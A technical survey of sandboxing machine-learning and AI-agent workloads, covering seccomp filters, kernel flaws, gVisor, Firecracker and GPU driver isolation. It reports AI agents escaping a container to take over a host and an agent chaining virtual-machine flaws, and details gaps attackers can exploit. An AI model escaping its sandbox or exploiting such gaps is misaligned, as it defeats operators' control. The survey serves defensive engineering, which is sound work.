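FreePart permits every call that appears at least once, which makes nine in this case. Across the frameworks, a function needed about six calls on average, and its whole group usually shared four of them. Grouping similar functions therefore keeps the lists short. FreePart's longest list for OpenCV has 56 calls, whereas SysPart's static analysis left at least 85 for each web server and database it covered.

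Some functions need mprotect or connect only the first time they run, to load library modules or contact the window system. FreePart runs every function once and then blocks both system calls, so a hijacked process cannot later use mprotect to make the framework's code writable. The loading process still needs mmap, so the filter would also have to check mmap's protection flags to stop an attacker from adding new executable memory.

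Ahad and colleagues also restrict ioctl, connect, select and fcntl to particular file descriptors. This gives limited protection, because a hijacked loading process could close a permitted descriptor and open another file, which might receive the same number. For select, the list of descriptors is in memory, which the filter cannot read.

### What the experiment found

Ahad and colleagues applied FreePart to 23 programs that used OpenCV, Caffe, PyTorch or TensorFlow. All the programs passed their own tests. FreePart stopped all the attacks, which used 18 known vulnerabilities. In one attack, a crafted picture crashed the image decoder of a drone that was using its camera to follow an object. Only the loading process crashed, and the user could still land the drone. Without FreePart, the whole control program would have crashed and the drone would have fallen.

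FreePart slowed the programs by 3.68% on average, compared with 9.7% without an optimization that avoids copying data through the program. When imread returns a picture that the program will pass straight to another framework function, FreePart gives the program only a reference. The process that runs the next function later copies the picture directly from the process that loaded it. About 95% of the copies could be made this way.

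More processes would confine an attacker further but add much more overhead. Adding a fifth process at random raised the average overhead by a factor of 1.4, mainly because it sometimes separated two drawing functions that work on the same picture many times in a loop.

The experiment also included a malicious PyTorch model that tried to start endless copies of itself. The filter blocked fork, which the processing functions never need. A payload that read files could have used allowed calls, but it would have had trouble sending anything out because the loading and processing lists contain neither write nor send. The loading list does contain mkdir, though, so an attacker could leave data in the names of new directories for another program to collect.

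Only a few of the 18 vulnerabilities let an attacker run code. Many could only crash a process, so those attacks tested the separation between processes, not the system-call filters. A hijacked processing function can also return false results, such as the wrong face, and FreePart cannot detect this.

### How far FreePart's results carry over

The vulnerabilities date from 2017 to 2021, and Caffe has since fallen out of use. PyTorch programs may now start a C++ compiler while they run, which is impossible for a process that cannot call fork and execve. Each framework update requires a new analysis, which took about an hour per program.

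The test machine had a GeForce RTX 2060, a small consumer GPU. A large language model may fill the memory of several GPUs and use many threads. FreePart gives each thread of the program its own four processes, so a server with 16 threads would need 64 processes. Several of these would have to share the GPU and the model's weights, which the tested programs hardly had to do. The figure of 3.68% is therefore good evidence for image-processing programs of that period, but not for a present-day language-model server.

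Ahad and colleagues also trust the kernel completely. An attacker who exploited a kernel flaw from one of the four processes could reach the program and the other three.

### A filter for an inference server

An inference server loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. Suppose a company runs one that is written in C++ and serves a single language model on an Nvidia GPU. The company trusts the server's developers, but not the model's publisher or the clients.

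The server can load its libraries, start the GPU driver and open its port before it reads the first byte of the model. The company can then tighten the filter twice, once before the server parses the model file and again before it accepts requests:

| Task | Preparation | Loading the model | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | openat, read, fstat, mmap and mprotect with execute permission | None | None |
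| Model file | openat | fstat, lseek, read, close | None |
| Memory | brk, mmap, munmap, mprotect, madvise | The same, without execute permission | The same, without execute permission |
| Threads | clone3, set_robust_list, rseq, futex | futex | futex |
| GPU | openat, ioctl, mmap, memfd_create | ioctl, mmap | ioctl, mmap, poll |
| Clients | socket, setsockopt, bind, listen | None | accept4, epoll_wait, recvfrom, sendto, close |

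These lists follow from what the tasks require, and a real server will need a few more calls. GPU libraries in particular may postpone some of their work until a function first runs, so the server needs a warm-up with requests of different lengths before it installs the last filter. In outline, that filter would be:

```
1  if arch is not 0xC000003E:                     kill the process
2  accept4, epoll_wait, poll, recvfrom, sendto,
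   write, close, futex, brk, munmap, madvise,
   getrandom, clock_nanosleep, restart_syscall,
   rt_sigreturn, exit, exit_group:                allow
3  mmap or mprotect without execute permission:   allow
4  ioctl on one of the GPU's descriptors:         allow
5  any other call:                                fail with EPERM
```

Line 2 permits write calls so the server can keep its log. Line 3 differs from FreePart, which refuses all mprotect calls after the first use. The standard C library's memory allocator uses mprotect when a thread needs more memory, so a busy server under FreePart's rule could fail to get that memory. Line 4 is less exposed to the weakness described above because the server can no longer open files. An attacker could make the GPU's old descriptor number refer to a client's connection, but not to another device.

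The filter assumes that the server starts all its threads in advance and keeps one model. Ollama, a popular local model server, loads whichever model a request names and starts a separate process to run it, so its main process must still be able to call `openat` and `execve`. The process that runs the model also handles the untrusted model file, and it could still install a similar filter after loading the model.

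Python servers are harder to confine, since they may import modules or compile code long after they start. If the filter has to keep allowing openat, Landlock should limit which files the server can open.

### The settings that ship with local model servers

Published service settings are much looser than this filter. NixOS, a Linux distribution, includes settings for Open WebUI, a web interface for local models. NixOS applies the following restrictions through systemd:

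| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| SystemCallFilter: @system-service, without @privileged | Permits systemd's general list for services, except calls meant for administrators |
| SystemCallArchitectures: native | Refuses 32-bit calls |
| RestrictAddressFamilies: AF_INET, AF_INET6, AF_UNIX | Permits internet and local sockets, but not AF_ALG |
| CapabilityBoundingSet: empty | Withholds all administrative capabilities |

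The general list also has to suit databases and mail servers, so it permits far more than a model needs. It includes execve, which systemd needs to start the service, and io_uring, which bypasses the third setting's ban on AF_ALG sockets. An operator can remove io_uring from the list if the server works without it.

NixOS runs Ollama under a temporary user account and makes new files private to that account. A change by abysssol, in *nixos/ollama*, moved the automatic download of models into a separate service. That service only runs `ollama pull`, which makes the main server fetch the model, so the main server still needs internet access. NixOS also keeps the server's models directory writable, so a compromised server could replace the models it will load next time.

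Device rules have caused more visible trouble than system-call filters. NixOS had to add Nvidia's and AMD's device files to Open WebUI's settings after the filter was in place. Caleb's *wyoming-faster-whisper fix CUDA devices not being detected* fixed a similar problem in a speech-recognition server by permitting the first Nvidia device and removing a setting that hid physical devices. The server keeps MemoryDenyWriteExecute on, so its developers evidently expect a GPU program to run without new executable memory. NeuralDrive, a small project that packages Ollama, removed all its device rules because they blocked CUDA even when they listed the right devices.

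Where execve stays available, an operator can still remove programs that an attacker could start. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, used system-call logs to find which files 15 machine-learning containers opened. The unused files made up as much as 80% of a container's size and contained 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities. Deleting unused files carries the same risk as building a filter from a short trace, because a rare request may need a file that the test never opened.

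### What a hijacked inference server can still do

Under the strict serving filter, an attacker who takes over the server cannot start a shell, open a file or connect to another machine. But the attacker is already a client, and the server has to send replies to clients. The compromised server could include another customer's prompt, or part of a secret model's weights, in a reply to the attacker. The filter would allow this because the server sends it with the same sendto call, over the same kind of connection, as any other reply.

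Inference servers make this worse by processing several customers' requests together, which uses the GPU more efficiently but puts all their prompts in one process's memory. Running a separate server process for each customer would protect the prompts, but each process may need its own copy of the model on the GPU.

The attacker can also change the answers that other customers receive. If a coding agent uses the server, a false answer could cause it to run a harmful command on a different machine, so the agent's sandbox must not depend on the model's output being trustworthy.

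Of the system calls left on the list, ioctl is the most dangerous to the kernel. The server needs it to send work to the GPU, and each command runs driver code inside the kernel, where a flaw could give the attacker control of the whole machine.

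## Kernel flaws and the use of a second kernel

When a filter permits a call, the host kernel runs the code behind it with full control of the machine. This applies to read and futex as much as to ioctl and the GPU driver. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that code can disable every layer of the sandbox. To reduce this risk, an operator can further limit the kernel code that the workload can reach, or give the workload its own kernel.

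### Flaws behind ordinary calls

A filter can hardly block futex for a machine-learning framework, because the framework's threads use it constantly. Whittaker (2026) reports in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* that the code behind this call contained a flaw for about 15 years. The flaw gives an ordinary user full administrator rights and may also allow escapes from containers. A filter can block the futex operations that a program never uses, because it can read the operation's code from a register. But to guard against this flaw, the filter's author would have had to block the right operation before anyone knew the flaw existed.

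Project Zero's *from chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a flaw in an optional feature of UNIX sockets. Chrome did not use the feature, but its sandbox for the processes that display web pages allowed it. Chrome now blocks the feature in those processes. The flaw affected only Linux 6.9 and later, so a kernel update could weaken the sandbox without any change to the filter.

### How many known flaws a filter blocks

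For each of their 45 kernel flaws, Rossi and colleagues counted how many of the nine servers had a filter that would have stopped an attack. Some of the results were:

| Call that leads to the flaw | Flaws | Servers protected by one filter for the whole run | Servers protected by the serving filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| keyctl, which manages keys in the kernel | 2 | 9 | 9 |
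| execve or execveat | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| setsockopt | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| bind | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| write | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 45 flaws, the single filters stopped 13 on every server and 12 on no server. If each flaw on each server counts as one case, the single filters stopped 211 of 405 cases (52%) and the serving filters stopped 250 (62%).

These percentages overstate the protection. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so a filter that blocks 62% of flaws does not stop 62% of attackers. Rossi and colleagues also chose flaws that attackers exploit through particular calls, and those are the flaws a filter can stop. Finally, the filters are for servers that do fairly regular work. A coding agent needs execve and clone all the time, so its filter would block fewer of the flaws in the same sample.

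In other ways the percentages are too low. SysComb does not check arguments, so it would count a server that needs socket as exposed to Copy Fail, even though a seccomp check of the address family blocks the direct route to that flaw. A count of known flaws also omits undiscovered flaws in code that the filter makes unreachable, and protection against those is the main reason to have a filter.

### What AI systems found in 2026

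AI systems found both the futex flaw and Copy Fail. Bugcrowd, which runs bug-hunting programmes, reports that the security firm Theori's system found Copy Fail in about an hour from a single prompt. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another flaw, in the code that schedules network traffic, that lets an attacker gain administrator rights. Anthropic states that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote working Linux exploits of this kind on its own.

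A much larger search followed in November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a group of AI agents that looked for kernel flaws, tested them and wrote patches. In one run, they confirmed 948 flaws that let a local user become administrator. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,300 per flaw. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) compares the cost per flaw with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a similar exploit. The agents examined about 7% of the kernel's code. They had picked the most promising parts, so the rest probably contains fewer flaws per line.

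OpenAI also tried the exploits in the environment of kernelCTF, a Google competition for attacks on a hardened kernel with a reduced attack surface. Only 21 of them gave administrator rights there. This suggests that hardening and a smaller attack surface help a great deal, but the test did not separate their effects or examine seccomp filters specifically. An attacker would still need only one of the 21 exploits to gain administrator rights. All the competition's entrants together had demonstrated 26 such exploits in 2026.

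Sandlock and FreePart both assume that the kernel has no flaw an attacker can use. That assumption was easier to defend when finding such a flaw took an expert weeks or months. Tools that speed up the search also help the kernel's developers, and each fix permanently removes a flaw from the machines that receive it. But a coding agent that follows planted instructions may be able to find or adapt a kernel exploit by itself. Protecting the kernel used to matter most when strangers shared a machine, but it now also matters when a capable agent runs on a single-user machine.

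### How gVisor handles a call

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the workload and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process on the host, written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. In gVisor's usual configuration, a system call goes through these steps:

1. The program executes the system-call instruction. A seccomp filter on its thread returns TRAP, so the host kernel does not carry out the call and starts a signal handler that gVisor has placed in the process.
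2. The handler passes the call's number and arguments to the Sentry, and the thread waits.
3. The Sentry carries out the call in its own code. It has its own process table, file tree and network stack, so it can answer getpid without asking the host for the process's ID.
4. If the call needs something from outside, such as the contents of a file, the Sentry makes one or more system calls to the host.
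5. The host kernel checks these calls against the Sentry's own filter.
6. The Sentry hands back the result, and the program continues.

The Sentry never lets the original call continue, so it avoids the race that affects supervisors. It copies a path from the program's memory once and uses only that copy.

An attacker usually has to take over the Sentry before attacking the host kernel code behind its permitted calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 84 such calls. Programs can make requests to the Sentry that aren't on this list, and the Sentry returns ENOSYS for io_uring. gVisor builds the filter when it starts, and Perot notes that some features, such as GPU access or direct use of the host's network, require looser rules.

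The Sentry still depends on the host's futex code, because its threads have to wait for one another. A program inside gVisor can cause host futex calls, but the Sentry sets their arguments. An attacker would first need to exploit a flaw in the Sentry to control those arguments freely.

### Firecracker and the filter around it

A microVM uses the processor's support for virtual machines. The workload runs on a complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, inside the virtual machine. The processor lets the guest kernel manage its own memory and processes, but returns control to the host when the guest attempts an operation it may not perform directly, such as using a device.

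Firecracker is the host process that creates a virtual machine and emulates its few devices, mainly a disk and a network card. KVM, a part of the host kernel, switches the processor in and out of the guest. Amazon uses Firecracker for its cloud services Lambda and Fargate, and several companies that host coding agents also use it (Prasakis, *SideKernel*, 2026).

System calls inside the guest go to the guest kernel, so the host's seccomp filter does not apply to them. An attacker can become administrator in the guest without gaining any rights on the host. To escape the guest, the attacker has to exploit a flaw in Firecracker or KVM. Firecracker therefore puts a seccomp filter on each of its threads, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that it permits 55 calls. The filters limit what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker, but they do not protect KVM from the guest, because the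 processor transfers control to KVM directly, without a system call.

### One file read in three designs

The Python line from the beginning, which reads the 343 bytes of clinic.rst, starts with an openat call and later makes a read call. Suppose the file is not yet in memory:

| Step | Filtered process | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python calls openat | The host kernel runs the filter, which allows the call | The host kernel traps the call and the Sentry takes over | The guest kernel takes over |
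| Something has to find the file | The host kernel follows the path and applies any Landlock rules | The Sentry follows the path in its own file tree and gets the host file opened through a filtered host call | The guest kernel follows the path in the file system on its virtual disk |
| Python calls read | The host kernel fetches the bytes from the disk | The Sentry reads the host file through another filtered host call | The guest kernel puts a request for a disk block in a queue, and Firecracker reads that block from a disk-image file through a filtered host call |
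| The bytes reach Python | The host kernel copies them into the process | The Sentry copies them into the process | Firecracker puts the block in the guest's memory, and the guest kernel copies the bytes into the process |

In the filtered process, the host kernel interprets a path, flags and addresses supplied by the program. Under gVisor, the host kernel receives calls that the Sentry constructs. With Firecracker, the host kernel only reads part of one large file, and if Python reads clinic.rst again, the guest kernel can usually supply the bytes from its own memory.

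Firecracker reads and writes the guest's disk as blocks, so a Landlock rule on the host cannot distinguish one guest file from another. The operator controls access by choosing what to put on the virtual disk, or by applying Landlock again inside the guest. The second kernel does not protect the private key if it is on that disk.

### What remains reachable

Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded the host calls that five products made in their default configurations. The lighter workload ran echo 100 times, and the heavier one started Python 100 times and imported the data libraries pandas and numpy.

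| Product and the software that isolates the workload | Different host calls, echo | Different host calls, Python | Calls that the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 5 | 8 | Unknown; 32 of 33 threads have a filter |
| E2B, Firecracker microVM | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| microsandbox, libkrun microVM | 22 | 25 | No filter |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| Daytona, runc container | 57 | 62 | No filter |

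The second and third columns describe normal work, and the last gives the limit for an attacker who has taken over the process. Microsandbox normally makes at most 25 different host calls, but an attacker who escaped from the guest into its host process could make any host call. Daytona has no filter because it starts its containers in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's default filter. An ordinary Docker container would have that filter, which by the study's count now permits 361 calls unconditionally.

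Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted published flaws in the two years to May 2026. They found four in runc, all of which could let a program escape, and three in gVisor, none of which could. Firecracker had two, both from 2026, that could let an attacker affect the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500, but that number exaggerates the difference because the kernel's developers assign an identifier to almost any fix that might affect security. libkrun had none, but that may only be because few people have looked. The study found no sign that its developers test it with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs.

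A second kernel is not a complete barrier either. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that combined several flaws in virtual-machine software into one attack.

### Whether ordinary programs still work

A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, so most programs that do not need special hardware behave as usual. gVisor imitates Linux, and a program may fail if the imitation differs in some detail. Tencent tested how often this happens, because it runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning, in which a coding agent gets a reward if its code passes the tests. If a test fails because of the sandbox, the agent can lose its reward for correct code.

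In Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 cases from ten sets of coding tasks both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. They then fixed gVisor's problems and compared again. The share of cases that passed, overall and for four of the sets, was:

| Tasks | Cases | Container | gVisor before the fixes | gVisor after the fixes |
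|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

gVisor's overall lead after the fixes doesn't mean that it runs programs better than Linux. On Multi-SWE-bench it was more than two points ahead even before the fixes, which probably reflects tests that pass on one run and fail on the next. Against that much noise, the overall difference of 0.13 points means little. The gain on SWE-smith is more informative, because nearly all of those tests pass in a container. There, the fixes closed almost the whole gap.

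A few causes accounted for many of the failures. gVisor lacked the copy_file_range call and some of the special files through which Linux reports its settings. It also mishandled poll, which waits for activity on a group of file descriptors. A program gives poll a list of the events it wants, and the kernel reports which ones occurred in a separate field. gVisor also changed the list of wanted events. As a result, the terminal program tmux never slept and used 96.6% of a processor core, compared with almost nothing in a container.

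Some failures came from race conditions in build tools such as Gradle and CMake rather than from flaws in gVisor. These race conditions rarely mattered on ordinary Linux but appeared more often when system calls took longer, and Tan and colleagues worked around them. With hundreds of thousands of projects in more than a dozen languages, they could not check every difference by hand, so they had AI agents compare the logs and source code and suggest the cause.

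The tests covered programs that run on the CPU, and Tencent could patch gVisor when it found a problem. An operator with unusual software will probably get results closer to those from before the fixes.

### Start-up time and running cost

Filtered processes start fastest because the launcher only has to install the rules. Sandlock ran echo in about 6 milliseconds. Firecracker's specification allows up to 125 milliseconds from the request to start a small microVM to the start of the first program in the guest. That limit excludes the time Python or a framework needs to load. Tan and colleagues write that gVisor starts faster than a microVM and uses fewer resources, but they give no timings.

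During the run, the cost depends mainly on how often the workload needs the kernel. A filter alone usually adds little, while a second kernel can cost more:

| Design | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Building a C++ library | Roughly a third longer |
| Firecracker | Computation with almost no input or output | Less than 5%, according to its specification |

The gVisor figure follows from Perot's build test with and without the filter. The test implies that gVisor added about 23 seconds to a build that would otherwise have taken about 72. A build opens many small files and starts many programs, so it is a hard case for gVisor. Long matrix multiplications would slow down far less, because the Sentry does not intervene in ordinary arithmetic.

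Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel, and somebody has to keep that kernel up to date. MicroVMs need access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented cloud machines do not offer because they are already virtual, so Tencent would have had to use whole physical servers. gVisor was considerably cheaper for Tencent because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines.

### Old versions inside current products

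A sandbox product usually includes a particular version of Firecracker, runc or similar software. If its developers do not update that version, customers stay exposed to flaws that have already been fixed elsewhere. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked this in May 2026:

| Product | Version in use | Known flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor 44.0, unchanged for at least 471 days and 12 releases | Two serious ones, with fixes available for at least 90 and 7 days |
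| E2B, when customers host it themselves | A Firecracker 1.14.1 build, unchanged for 399 days by the study's count | At least one serious one, with a fix available for at least 44 days |
| E2B's own cloud service | Not public | Unknown |
| gVisor | Current | None of those in the study |
| Daytona, installed as its manual describes | Current, because Docker supplies runc | None of the runc flaws in the study |

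The figures of 399 and 471 days are the age of the version, not how long customers went without a needed fix, which was between one week and three months for the known flaws. The 399-day figure is also doubtful, because the study dates E2B's choice to April 2025, but the Firecracker 1.14 series appeared only late that year. The 44-day figure does not depend on that date, because it is counted from 7 April 2026, when Firecracker's developers released the fix.

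In the study, the typical delay between the announcement of a flaw and its fix is zero days for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc. Their developers usually keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, so this figure does not show that they worked quickly. gVisor's developers often release a fix first and announce the flaw later. In four recent cases, customers who installed each new release had the fix 165 to 458 days before the announcement.

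Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five products but used an up-to-date version of runc, while Arrakis ran a separate kernel under an outdated version of Cloud Hypervisor. An operator therefore has to check the sandbox software's version as well as its design, and keep the host kernel updated. On 19 July 2026, according to SecurityWeek, AI agents at OpenAI used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape their container and take over the host machine.

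A filter can help during such delays because an operator can often add a rule and restart the workload sooner than install a new kernel on every machine. For Copy Fail, Bugcrowd advised operators to either patch within 24 hours or block AF_ALG sockets immediately if untrusted programs could create them. Operators who had already blocked these sockets could patch on their normal schedule.

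## GPU drivers and code that runs on the GPU

To multiply two matrices on an Nvidia GPU, a PyTorch process needs many system calls for the preparation and usually none to start the multiplication itself. Take these three lines:

```
a = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda")
b = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda")
c = a @ b
```

Each matrix occupies 64 MiB, and the last line takes about 69 billion multiplications.

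### From PyTorch to the GPU

PyTorch passes a matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, which chooses a suitable GPU program. The underlying CUDA library communicates with the driver in the operating-system kernel through device files. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists /dev/nvidiactl for the driver as a whole, /dev/nvidia0 for the first GPU, and /dev/nvidia-uvm for memory that the CPU and GPU share.

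| Stage | What the CUDA library does | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Opens the device files and checks the driver's version | openat, ioctl |
| Set-up | Creates objects in the driver, such as an address space on the GPU and a queue for work | ioctl |
| Memory | Reserves GPU memory for the matrices | ioctl |
| Mapping | Makes the queue and some of the GPU's control registers appear in the process's own memory | openat, ioctl, mmap |
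| Launch | Writes the locations of the GPU program and the matrices into the queue, then writes to a control register to alert the GPU | None |
| Result | Queues a copy to main memory if Python prints a value from c, and waits for it | Often none, or poll if the thread sleeps |

PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory for reuse, so a loop that repeats the multiplication soon stops calling ioctl to allocate memory. Many graphics drivers, by contrast, receive each batch of work through ioctl.

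### One number for many commands

An ioctl call takes a descriptor, a command number and, usually, the address of a structure. CUDA does most of its set-up with command 0xC020462A. The first half of that number gives the direction of the data and the size of the structure, which is 32 bytes. The 46 marks a command for Nvidia's driver, and 2A means "control".

A filter can check this entire number because it is in a register. The 32-byte structure is in memory, and it holds the number of the control command, the object the command applies to, and the address of another structure with the command's settings. gVisor's developers describe this as "essentially another level of ioctls". A minimal CUDA program they traced used more than 50 control commands, all under the same number in the register. One reports the GPU's name and another schedules a queue. Nine did not seem to exist in the open-source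 version of Nvidia's driver. Because a filter cannot read the structure, it has to allow all of these commands or none.

The same problem affects the command that creates objects. The program created 13 kinds of object, but the kind is also stored in memory, so a filter can't check it. In this trace, a filter could distinguish only 14 commands for the main driver and 10 for the shared-memory driver. The syd sandbox lets operators allow or deny ioctl requests by name, according to Exherbo's *SYD(7)*. Names are easier to read than hexadecimal numbers, but a rule that allows Nvidia's "control" request still allows everything inside it.

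### What the GPU does without the kernel

Code on the GPU makes no ordinary system calls. It can calculate, and it can read and write the memory that the driver has mapped into its address space, but it has no instruction for asking Linux to open a file or connect to a server. When GPU code calls CUDA's printf, for example, the text goes into a buffer, and the CUDA library in the process on the CPU later prints it with a write call, which the filter checks.

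The filter therefore controls how a process obtains memory and queues on the GPU, but not what the GPU then computes. It cannot distinguish a matrix multiplication from cryptocurrency mining. An attacker who takes over the inference server from the earlier example can use a GPU program to search the other customers' prompts in the server's GPU memory without making a system call.

An operator could forbid ioctl once the server has warmed up. The attacker could then no longer reach the driver's command code, but the server would fail if it later needed more GPU memory. The attacker could also still launch GPU programs, because the queue and the control register would remain mapped into the process, much as a process can keep reading a file it opened before it was confined.

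The GPU can also access main memory. To speed up copying, a program can register a buffer with the driver, which fixes the buffer's pages in place and gives the GPU access to them. The GPU then reads and writes those pages without going through the kernel. If a flaw in the driver gave the GPU access to the wrong pages, a GPU program could change another process's memory or the kernel's, and neither seccomp nor Landlock would check those writes.

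### What separates the users of one GPU

When two processes share a GPU, the driver gives each its own GPU address space, and the GPU's hardware translates every memory access through it. Programs refer to the driver's objects, such as memory blocks, by number. By default, the driver refuses a request if the object belongs to a different /dev/nvidiactl descriptor, so an attacker who guesses the number of another customer's memory block cannot use it.

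Both protections depend on a correct driver, since it sets up the address spaces and checks the numbers. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets several processes run on the GPU at the same time to use it more fully. It protects their memory from one another but doesn't isolate errors, so one customer's faulty program can crash other customers' work. For this reason, gVisor's developers were unsure whether sandboxed containers should have access to the service. Some data-centre GPUs can instead be split in hardware into instances, each with its own share of the memory and computing units.

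The simplest protection is to give a workload only the GPUs it needs, but products do not always do this. At the time of its GPU roadmap, OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source sandbox for coding agents, gave a Docker or Podman container every GPU on the machine by default. Its developers planned to change the default to one GPU.

### How nvproxy handles a command

gVisor's second kernel, the Sentry, normally carries out system calls in its own code. It cannot do this for GPU commands without reimplementing Nvidia's driver, so it forwards them through a component named nvproxy. Suppose a PyTorch program in gVisor asks for the GPU's name:

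1. The program calls ioctl with 0xC020462A, and the call goes to the Sentry.
2. Nvproxy looks up the number in its list for the installed driver version. If the number is missing, the call fails and gVisor logs a warning.
3. Nvproxy copies the 32-byte structure into the Sentry's memory, reads the control command there and looks it up in a further list.
4. It copies the structure with the command's settings too, and replaces the program's addresses with addresses in the Sentry's memory. Some commands also contain file descriptors, which nvproxy translates into the matching host descriptors.
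5. The Sentry makes the ioctl call to the host. The host kernel runs the Sentry's seccomp filter, which allows the number, and then the driver's code.
6. Nvproxy copies the answer back to the program.

Nvproxy reads the structures, so it can apply the rule that the filter on an ordinary process could not. It also avoids the race between check and use, because it passes the driver the same copy it checked.

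Registering a buffer takes more work because the driver needs an address in the calling process, which is now the Sentry, but the buffer is in the program's memory. According to the 2023 design, the Sentry holds the program's pages in place, maps them as one continuous range in its own memory and passes that address to the driver. It can then remove the mapping, but must keep the pages in place until the program frees the buffer.

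The matrices never pass through the Sentry, because the program maps GPU memory directly, as it would without gVisor, and launches its work through the mapped queue. gVisor's *GPU Support* therefore describes the effect on performance as negligible for programs that spend most of their time on the GPU. This direct access also means that nvproxy, like a system-call filter, has no control over the computation.

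For each driver version, gVisor keeps four lists of what a program may use: commands for the main driver, commands for the shared-memory driver, control commands, and kinds of object. Its developers compiled the lists by running many GPU programs and recording what they used. A program that needs anything else fails until someone adds the missing item to the lists. By default, the lists cover computing and monitoring. An operator can add graphics and video, but this exposes more of the driver. A program in gVisor can use only the three kinds of device file in the matrix example, so it cannot reach the files for display settings or for dividing up a GPU.

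### Why the driver version has to match

Nvidia does not promise to keep the structures behind these commands the same between driver releases. This doesn't affect ordinary programs, because Nvidia ships the CUDA library and the kernel driver together. Nvproxy sits between the two and replaces addresses in the structures, so its code must match the layout each release uses. If a new release moved an address by eight bytes, an outdated nvproxy would replace the wrong bytes and pass the program's own address to the driver, which would then look it up in the Sentry's memory.

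gVisor therefore accepts only driver versions that its developers have added by name. The selection follows the versions that Google offers in its Kubernetes service, and support ends when Google drops one. An operator can force gVisor to treat an unknown driver as a known version, but the developers don't support this and reject bug reports from such set-ups.

The strict match can delay security fixes. In 2023, Nvidia disclosed sizeable batches of driver flaws every three to four months. gVisor may not yet accept a fixed driver on the day it is released, so the operator has to choose between a driver with known flaws and a sandbox without a working GPU.

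### What remains exposed in the host driver

If the host driver's code for a forwarded command has a flaw, a workload running in gVisor can still trigger it. gVisor's developers acknowledge this and say timely driver updates are imperative with or without gVisor. gVisor also does not check the memory that the GPU accesses directly, and it adds no hardware isolation beyond what the driver sets up.

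Nvproxy blocks access to flaws in commands outside its lists. The number of such flaws is unknown. The developers could not estimate it in 2023 because Nvidia's announcements gave too little detail. The protection is weaker against an attacker who has taken over the Sentry. The Sentry's seccomp filter checks only the outer number, so the attacker could send any control command under 0xC020462A, including those nvproxy would have refused.

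The rest of the kernel stays as well protected as it is in gVisor without a GPU. That protection matters a lot for a PyTorch program, which also decodes files, starts threads and uses the network.

### The sandbox where nvidia-smi worked and CUDA did not

In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) advertised that OpenShell gave agents a GPU "without relaxing any security controls". OpenShell's filter then did little except restrict sockets. On 2 April, its developers blocked nine more calls (johntmyers, 2026, *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls*). One was memfd_create, which evalbox also blocks to keep programs from getting around Landlock. Docker's default filter allows memfd_create, and also ptrace on any recent kernel, although the change describes all nine as calls that Docker's filter blocks.

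A user then reported to OpenShell that no CUDA program would start in versions 0.0.53 and 0.0.54. The tool nvidia-smi, which lists the GPUs and their load, and the graphics interface Vulkan both worked, but CUDA failed with error 304, "OS call failed or operation not supported on this OS". Nvidia-smi only reads information from the driver, while a CUDA program has to create an address space and queues and prepare memory, so a sandbox can easily support nvidia-smi but break CUDA.

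The user blamed the program's failure on the sandbox's block on memfd_create and had some good evidence, but the report does not include a run with memfd_create allowed and everything else unchanged. A direct call to memfd_create failed in the sandbox, turning Landlock off did not help, and the same program worked when Docker started it in the same container outside OpenShell's restrictions. However, the direct call shows only that the block was active, and starting the program through Docker removes every restriction at once.

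OpenShell's developers found a different cause for CUDA failures in their GPU sandboxes. When CUDA starts, it writes the names of its threads to files under /proc, where Linux exposes information about processes. The sandbox's Landlock rules could make /proc read-only. *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026), merged on 3 June, makes /proc writable in every sandbox with a GPU. The change was meant to get the developers' GPU tests running again, and it left memfd_create blocked.

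Error 304 gives little indication of which restriction caused it. In 2024, radkris-git reported the same symptoms with nsjail, another sandbox launcher, in *How to mount GPU devices correctly in nsjail?* The nvidia-smi command worked, but PyTorch failed with error 304. That configuration set no seccomp policy, so some other restriction must have been responsible.

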